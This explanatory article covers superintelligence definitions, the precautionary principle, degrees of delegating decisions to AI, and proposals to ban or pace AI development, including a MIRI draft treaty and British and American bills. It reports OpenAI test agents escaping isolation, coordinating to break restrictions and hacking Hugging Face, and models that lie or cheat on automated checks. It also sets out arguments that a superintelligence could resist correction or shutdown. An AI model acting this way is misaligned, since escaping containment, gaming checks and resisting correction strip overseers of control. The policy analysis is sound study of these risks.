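# Precaution about superintelligence, and which decisions should stay with humans

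## Superintelligence, precaution and the handing over of decisions

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human performance on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and researchers disagree about when anyone will and how dangerous it would be. But governments and companies have to decide whether to restrict its development now or wait until they know more. Hospitals, courts and armed forces already face the related question of which decisions people should keep for themselves as AI gets better at making them.

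### What counts as superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a technical report on how AI might move past the human level, defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in virtually every field. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, and AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins, but neither qualifies because each does only one thing. The report sets a far lower bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks.

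The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition launched in October 2025 by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, sets a lower bar: AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". On the most natural reading, a system could meet that definition by outperforming every individual, even if it could not outperform a research institute with several thousand staff. A law using the petition's definition would therefore start to apply earlier than one using the report's.

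Neither definition includes a way to measure whether a system meets it. *From AGI to ASI* uses a hypothetical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. The score rises smoothly and has no point that separates AGI from superintelligence, so lawmakers who wanted a threshold would have to pick one.

In December 2026 the strongest AI systems are well ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* uses the word "spikey" for this unevenness. *From AGI to ASI* lists recent results that include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program between programming languages in under two weeks. AI has also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating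 system and drafted the patches. The same report describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s, when lawmakers restricted substances they suspected of damaging forests and seas without waiting for conclusive evidence. People have since written many versions of it, and the differences matter a good deal for AI.

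Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the standard weak version of the precautionary principle. Where damage may be serious or irreversible, states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective protection. A government that accepts this can still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the harm is too small, but not because the science is unfinished.

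The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Its best-known statement came from 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists whom the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) helped bring together. Their text, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, and requires the activity's proponent to make the case for it. It drops both of the Rio limits, so the harm need not be serious or irreversible and the precautions need not be cost-effective. The participants did ask for an open and democratic process that examines all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

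Under the weak version, a government could require AI companies to run safety tests even if no one has proved that superintelligence is dangerous. Under the strong version, a company would have to show that superintelligence is safe before building it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* takes the strong version, calling for a prohibition on development until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Requiring public buy-in goes beyond proof of safety, since voters could refuse a system that every expert trusted.

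### Risk, uncertainty and irreversibility

How much precaution makes sense depends partly on what people can know about the danger. Most of this debate still relies on a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which defines risk as uncertainty that someone can measure. A company that insures houses against fire cannot tell which house will burn, but it can work out how many will burn in a year from its records of many similar houses. Someone who gives up a job to open the first bookshop in a small town has no such records, because the situation is close to unique, and so cannot calculate the odds that the shop will thrive, barely survive or fail. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty, where the possible outcomes are known but cannot be assigned probabilities.

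Knight conceded, though later retellings tend to omit it, that the bookseller will form a rough estimate anyway and act on it. When only a single case is at issue, he thought, whether the odds can be measured makes no difference to how people act. People do the same with superintelligence. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. There is no record of earlier superintelligences to check such an estimate against, and people disagree about whether policy should rest on it.

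Uncertainty about yearly growth compounds in forecasts of AI progress. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies three yearly trends. Computing per dollar grows 1.5 times, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. Over a decade, tenfold yearly growth makes effective computing power ten billion times larger. Fivefold growth would make it about ten million times larger, a thousandth as much. How much capability a given amount of computing produces is also unknown.

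Irreversibility is separate from uncertainty. A homeowner who fells a two-hundred-year-old oak cannot get it back, so it may be worth waiting a year to be sure, even if the tree will probably have to come down. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". Knight similarly wrote that a sensible person can usually treat a gamble as one among many in a lifetime, except when a whole fortune or a life is at stake. People who fear extinction from superintelligence see it as one of these exceptions, and some of them turn to maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

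### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision, or accepting its advice without independent judgment. It comes in degrees. Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with signs of a blood infection, and someone has to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory identifies the bacterium.

| Degree | What the AI system does | If no doctor acts |
|---|---|---|
| AI informs | Estimates which bacteria are likely and which drugs would work on each | The patient gets no antibiotic |
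| AI recommends | Names one drug and a dose | The patient gets no antibiotic |
| AI decides and a human can veto | Sends an order that the pharmacy fills after twenty minutes unless a doctor cancels it | The patient gets the drug |
| AI decides alone | Sends the order and changes it as test results come in, with no doctor reviewing it | The patient gets the drug |

Engineers have finer scales, such as a ten-level one by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, but most of the dispute is about the step from an AI that recommends to one that decides subject to a human veto. When the AI only recommends, there is a human in the loop, meaning that the AI's choice takes effect only if a person approves it. With a veto, the choice takes effect unless someone objects, so a doctor who is busy elsewhere has in effect approved it. A doctor at the end of a night shift who approves every recommendation unread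 has also delegated the decision, whatever the hospital's rules require. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias.

It can also be hard to tell how much one is handing over. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, reports the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene's point that a person who steers a walking robot does not choose the angle of every joint, and nobody minds. Greene worried more about open-ended tasks. A manager who asks an employee to fix a problem does not add "but don't murder anybody", because the employee already knows. An AI system may lack that background knowledge. If its only goal were to clear infections quickly, it might give every patient the hospital's last-resort antibiotic and breed resistant bacteria.

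### Where the two questions come from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, raised both questions in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began with speed, arguing that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but that their understanding can come long after the machine has finished its task. Checkers programs of the time already learned from past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the people who had programmed them.

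To correct such a machine, its operators need a way to stop it and need to know in time that they should. Wiener compared operators without that knowledge to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall because they get no feedback about where their limbs are. He concluded that when a machine's action is too fast and too final for anyone to step in, people had better be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

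His most serious example was nuclear war. The programmers of a learning machine in charge of the launch button would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won by those rules but destroyed the country.

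A milder version of Wiener's problem occurred in 2026. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI realized what had happened only afterward.

Wiener still expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, but the British statistician I. J. Good did not. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. People now usually call the process recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research.

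Good thought someone would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. His reasoning about the loop does not depend on the date, though it does assume that each round of improvement makes the next one easy enough. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open whether that assumption holds. Growth could speed up as AI takes over AI research, but frictions normally flatten such curves in finite systems, and nobody knows where that would happen in this case. Good's paper does not fully support either side of the debate over precaution. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, but it also says the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

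In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should keep some decisions even if computers become able to make them.

Both concerns appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed. Principle 16, on human control, is that "humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". It does not name any decision that people should keep, and a society that freely chose to hand over every decision would comply. Greene told Conn that it was not clear what violating the principle would mean. Principle 19, on capability caution, is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI where there is no consensus. Principle 22 calls for strict control of self-improving systems. None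 of the principles forbids building superintelligence, though the institute called for a prohibition eight years later.

### How the questions connect

A hospital that lets an AI system choose antibiotics can reverse that decision. It can compare results for the system's patients and its doctors' patients, and switch the system off if the results are bad, as long as the doctors have kept their skills. With a superintelligence, both steps are in doubt. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn that she did not know how people could trust a system vastly smarter than themselves, because the traditional methods of verification seem to break down. Switching it off may also fail if the system has reasons to resist and the means to do so. People cannot take back decisions they have handed to a system they can no longer correct, and building such a system could amount to delegating a great many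 decisions at once.

A person's view on whether to build superintelligence does not settle which decisions they would hand over to machines. An oncologist might sign the petition against superintelligence and still want a well-tested AI system to set radiation doses without her, because she can check a narrow system against results and replace it. Her objection to superintelligence is about safety and would weaken with better evidence that it was safe. A judge might want superintelligence as soon as possible for the medicines it could discover, and still refuse to let any machine sentence a defendant, even if its sentences were flawless, because he thinks only another person has the standing to punish.

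### The main positions

The most restrictive camp wants to prohibit superintelligence until stated conditions are met. Supporters of pacing would limit how fast capabilities advance, without stopping development, to give safety research and public institutions time to catch up. Their opponents reply that restrictions delay cures and prosperity, and that the lead would pass to whoever ignores the rules. Some developers want to build superintelligence and admit that they do not know how to keep it safe. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* argues that because such a system could keep improving itself, people would have to contain it and align it (make it pursue the goals its developers or users intend) "constantly, in perpetuity".

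One camp would reserve some decisions for people however good AI becomes, usually those in which someone has to answer to the person affected. Another would give each decision to whichever decides better, the human or the AI, arguing that refusing to do so harms patients when the human decides worse. Many governments and professional bodies prefer a middle course, in which AI may take part in almost any decision as long as a person keeps meaningful human control, meaning that the person understands the decision, can change it and is responsible for it. Critics on both sides doubt that a tired doctor with twenty minutes to cancel an order has that kind of control.

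## The case for banning superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody can reliably set a superintelligence's goals and that nobody could correct it after a mistake. They conclude that people would get only one attempt, and that anyone who wants to build a superintelligence should first have to show that the attempt will succeed.

### Why there might be no second attempt

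Engineers produce an AI model's behavior through an automated training process rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody can edit those weights to give a model a chosen goal, or predict with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about twenty years.

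MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, make the fullest case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare training with evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which gave people a taste for sweetness. That taste led people to energy when sweet things were foods like fruit and honey, but much later they invented sucralose, which is sweet and supplies almost no energy. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful might acquire a different aim that happened to produce helpful behavior during training. A superintelligence would have far more options than any model has in training, so it would have more ways to pursue that aim at people's expense.

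Scher and colleagues, who are researchers at MIRI, point to the failures of current models. Users can still write prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Despite developers' efforts, models still lie to users and cheat on tasks, for instance by passing an automated check without doing the work. If developers cannot fix these problems, the researchers doubt that they will solve the much harder problem of aligning superintelligence in time. But a model that cheats on a programming test is very different from one that would seize power, and Scher and colleagues say they are offering intuitions about alignment and not a full defense. The failures are better evidence for the more modest claim that current training gives developers only approximate control.

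Imperfect control is good enough for most technologies. When an airliner crashes, investigators look for the fault and the manufacturer fixes it in the rest of the fleet. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this way of learning fails with a system far more capable than people, because the system could foresee and block attempts to correct it. Developers can test their control methods only on weaker systems, so they would find out whether the methods work on a superintelligence by building one. Scher and colleagues think that if the methods failed, the system might kill people, either deliberately, to stop them from making a competing AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

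In 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped onto the internet. More than 1,000 agents coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. People could investigate this smaller failure of control afterward and learn from it, but supporters of a ban expect no such chance with a system that understands its restrictions better than its operators do.

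Scher and colleagues argue that the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems capable enough to make a failure permanent. They are responding to the objection that capabilities will grow gradually, so developers can use each generation of models to prepare for the next. They add that recursive self-improvement could produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years, which would leave little time to prepare. Nobody has seen either thing happen, so this part of the argument rests mostly on reasoning about future systems.

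If there is only one attempt at building superintelligence, proof that it is dangerous would come too late to act on. Supporters of a ban therefore adopt the strong version of the precautionary principle.

### How likely the disaster has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to certain that any superintelligence developers build with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone. Anyone who accepts this doesn't need to weigh a ban against the benefits of superintelligence, because nobody would live to enjoy them.

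Someone can reject that prediction and still support a ban. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments demand strict safeguards in the nuclear industry and elsewhere against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

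The 10% comes from expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern AI, has said 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. None of them has a record of past cases to work from, which is the difficulty Knight described. But the argument doesn't depend on a precise estimate, because even a 1% chance would give an expected toll of 80 million. The objection that delay also causes deaths, by postponing new medicines, is harder to answer.

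### When the ban would end

The argument of the *Statement on Superintelligence* depends only on a serious chance of disaster, which helps to explain why people with different politics and different hopes for the technology signed it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Bengio hopes to advance toward superintelligence once scientists know how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", while the actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, sees no need for it at all.

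The petition's first condition for lifting the ban is scientific consensus on safety. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and signed the petition, says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That demand is only partly like ordinary safety rules. A drug company knows which trials it must run and which agency will judge them, but the one-sentence petition specifies neither a test nor a judge, so a law would have to supply both. Scientists who disagree about the danger now might go on disagreeing for decades, and some of the experiments that could settle the matter might need systems that the ban forbids.

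The second condition, public buy-in, does not specify which public has to agree or how to measure its agreement. In a national US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the petition, 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The 5% figure does not show that, because the other 95% might include people who are undecided or who would accept a race with rules. The 64% figure is better evidence for the petition, though the poll covered only one country and the petition's organizers released it.

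### What a ban would consist of

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed plan for a ban, a draft international agreement from November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on its executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Both countries have to take part because a halt by cautious countries alone would not last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

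The agreement limits the size of training runs, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer needs approval, and the coalition monitors the run |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

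These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so neither company could legally repeat its training run. People could keep using AI that already exists, as long as it is safe.

Scher and colleagues propose a low limit on computing because nobody knows how much it takes to produce a dangerous system. Setting the limit too low would deprive the world of some useful AI, but setting it too high could be fatal. They also want AI development to stop before anyone builds human-level AI that could automate AI research.

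A fixed limit on computing also gets looser every year, because better algorithms yield a more capable model from the same amount of computing. *From AGI to ASI* assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after fifteen months, a training run at the 10^24 limit would match one that had previously needed 4 × 10^24, the size of DeepSeek-R1's. The coalition could lower the limits, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as algorithms improved.

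To enforce the limits, the coalition would need to know where the world's AI chips are and what their owners do with them. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the chips are expensive and specialized, only a few companies make them, and a leading model needs thousands. Intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption data, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. The coalition would track new chips from the factory to prevent smuggling.

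No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, though a training run might get only half of that in practice. At that rate, 16 would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily but would struggle to complete a prohibited run. Linking many small clusters would be faster, so the cap works only if the coalition also finds most of the chips.

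Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running finished models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. The inspectors would need continuing physical access at first, while the coalition developed tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that would allow more uses of AI with fewer visits. Because the United States and China do not trust each other, each could also verify compliance by its own means. A government determined to cheat might still evade these checks.

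Chip controls cannot stop someone from discovering a more efficient way to train a model. The draft agreement therefore prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence, including some machine learning research, and research that would make compliance harder to verify. The coalition would check this through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means.

The restrictions on research are the most severe part of the plan. A graduate student could break the law with a theoretical result and a laptop, and inspectors could not detect that work by measuring a building's electricity use. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted, but many of the methods that could make a dangerous system more capable also improve ordinary software for translation or medical imaging. They concede that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse but argue that the current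 course creates more. Their reason for including the restrictions is still hard to dismiss. If algorithms kept improving at the present rate, developers would soon be able to build the systems that the training limits were meant to prevent without exceeding those limits.

Coalition members would restrict exports of AI chips and the equipment used to make them. They would pressure countries outside the coalition with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt projects aimed at superintelligence. The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. They propose reaching the full agreement in stages.

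They acknowledge that under their plan the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would lose money. In 2025 they thought the plan would technically be enough to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but they said that the political will did not exist and that further advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

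### The British and American bills

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, which the nonprofit ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the American one. The British provisions in the table come from ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the American ones come from the sponsors' descriptions.

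| | UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralize or get around the government, armed forces, police or intelligence services | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
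| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Penalty for a company | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | The "corporate death penalty", a term for forcing a company to dissolve |
| Duration of the ban | No end date | Permanent |

Both bills go further than the petition in that their bans would stay in force even after scientists and the public agreed that superintelligence was safe. Parliament or Congress would have to pass another law to end them.

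The British definition depends on what a system could do to the state, not on how it compares with people at cognitive tasks. An AI that surpassed every mathematician but could not threaten the government would fall outside it, while a narrower system that was good at sabotage might qualify. A court could not easily apply this definition before the damage was done, so much of the draft deals with precursors to superintelligence.

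Suppliers of large amounts of computing power would have to record who their customers are and what the computing is for. Developers would have to take precautions against improving four skills in their systems: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. The precautions would include filtering the training data and making sure that training does not reward those skills. Before setting the rules, the minister would have to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" with the evidence that the rules would reduce the risk and restrict no more than necessary. The minister would then have to review the assessment at least every six months.

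A developer could commit the main offense recklessly as well as deliberately. If its work materially improved one of the four skills, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could help to produce superintelligence. The developer could not defend a deliberate violation by citing intended benefits or compliance with a voluntary safety code. On conviction, the court would order the model forfeited and normally destroyed. Much ordinary progress could come close to what the draft prohibits, because a model that gets better at finding bugs in software also gets better at finding ways to break into it. The draft does require the burden of the precautions to be proportionate to the risk.

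Automating AI research would be a separate crime with the same maximum sentence of life in prison. The draft makes an exception when a person specifies or approves the aims and methods before each important stage of the research. A researcher who approved every machine-designed experiment without reading it might still satisfy this wording.

Under ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, inspectors could test a company's models without letting the company watch. The minister could order a developer to stop a dangerous activity for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the developer had broken no rule. But the offenses would cover only activities in the United Kingdom, so a company that worked entirely in California could carry on. The bill therefore presents the domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement, which the British government would have a legal duty to seek.

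The bill is unlikely to pass. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and Parliament gives these so little time that they rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support the ban but is considering narrower measures on national security risks. Sobel presents the bill as a way to make the government confront the threat before Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He belongs to a group of more than 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules on the most powerful AI.

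Sanders and Casar, the American sponsors, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they published on September 3, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. That could cover a system no better than an ordinary person, which most researchers would call AGI. By September 23, they were describing AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

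Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get federal approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

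The most disputed part of the bill is its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them.

In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that the proposed ban would outlaw AI that companies already use. He quotes the sponsors' statement that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". He also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. The criminal penalties would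 apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Supporters of a ban can reply that a law against superintelligence has to take effect before superintelligence exists, and that it should stop systems that speed up AI research. Scher and colleagues also want to halt development at that stage. This answers the complaint that the bill covers systems less capable than superintelligence, but it does not justify the ban on possession. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs. Yet a hospital might break the law by using a general-purpose AI model that could also automate AI research or deceive someone. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by restricting new training and leaving existing models in use, and Congress could amend the bill to do the same.

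Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for a more measured approach.

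In November 2026 the Senate and House versions were both still in committee. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill after the current Congress ends in early January. President Trump, who could veto it, told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Casar now wants a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

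## The case for slowing AI development without banning it

Supporters of pacing would let AI advance only as fast as safety research can keep up. They argue that governments and companies must build the means to slow development before they need them. Many of these supporters work at the companies that would have to slow down.

### The July 2026 statement

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow them all down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

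They made the request early because such tools take years to put in place. Governments would have to agree on what to measure, train inspectors and find ways to check on each other. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that if governments wait until a slowdown is urgent, they will either fail to coordinate or fall back on much worse methods.

The statement's 1,386 signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. According to an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The organizers seem to have sought signatures mainly from senior staff, so these percentages are weak evidence of what other employees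 think.

The signatories disagree about what should happen next. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it. His colleague Dean Ball does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. Senior people in the industry evidently want the option of slowing down but might not agree on when to use it.

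### Amodei's three steps

By September, Amodei wanted to start slowing down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in the pause some people had proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

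Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside each leading company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Some countries already place supervisors inside banks. The rest of the plan depends on this step, because a company that agrees to slow down needs to know its rivals are doing the same.

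Anthropic committed to the step at once. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it planned to admit evaluators from several organizations and let them track how much of its AI research is done by AI. By November it had begun working with them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, TheWrap reported. OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluator, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*.

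Other companies have made a looser commitment. On September 29, leaders of Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside evaluator and put a board committee in charge of the process. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also sets no common evaluator or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

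Evaluators with good access may still be unable to publish much of their evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. That concern is sensible for a company that wants the whole field to slow down, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

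Next, Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The companies that signed the accord have promised to meet regularly to develop standards, but have not agreed to limit the speed of development.

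According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei also accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports that nobody she asked in Washington could say clearly how large a lead would be enough.

The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify what the other does. In the meantime, the United States would keep its export controls on AI chips. So far, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments handle an emergency, but it would not slow AI development.

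In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would make parts of his plan compulsory. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, accept embedded evaluators and submit to independent testing, and the government could block unsafe models. Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks and moving more than 100 employees from improving capabilities to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

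### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, was published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They call for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, whereas most safety proposals treat alignment as the goal. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

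A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The first test would cover monitoring, because models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, and they want every leading company to commit to the same.

A limit has to be based on a measurement, and OpenAI prefers perplexity, which it would use alongside other evaluations. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is when predicting tokens in text it has not seen before.

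Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next. The product is 1/64, and its cube root, a kind of average, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model is about as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely words. A better model that assigned 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 to the same words would have a perplexity of about 2.5. A model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

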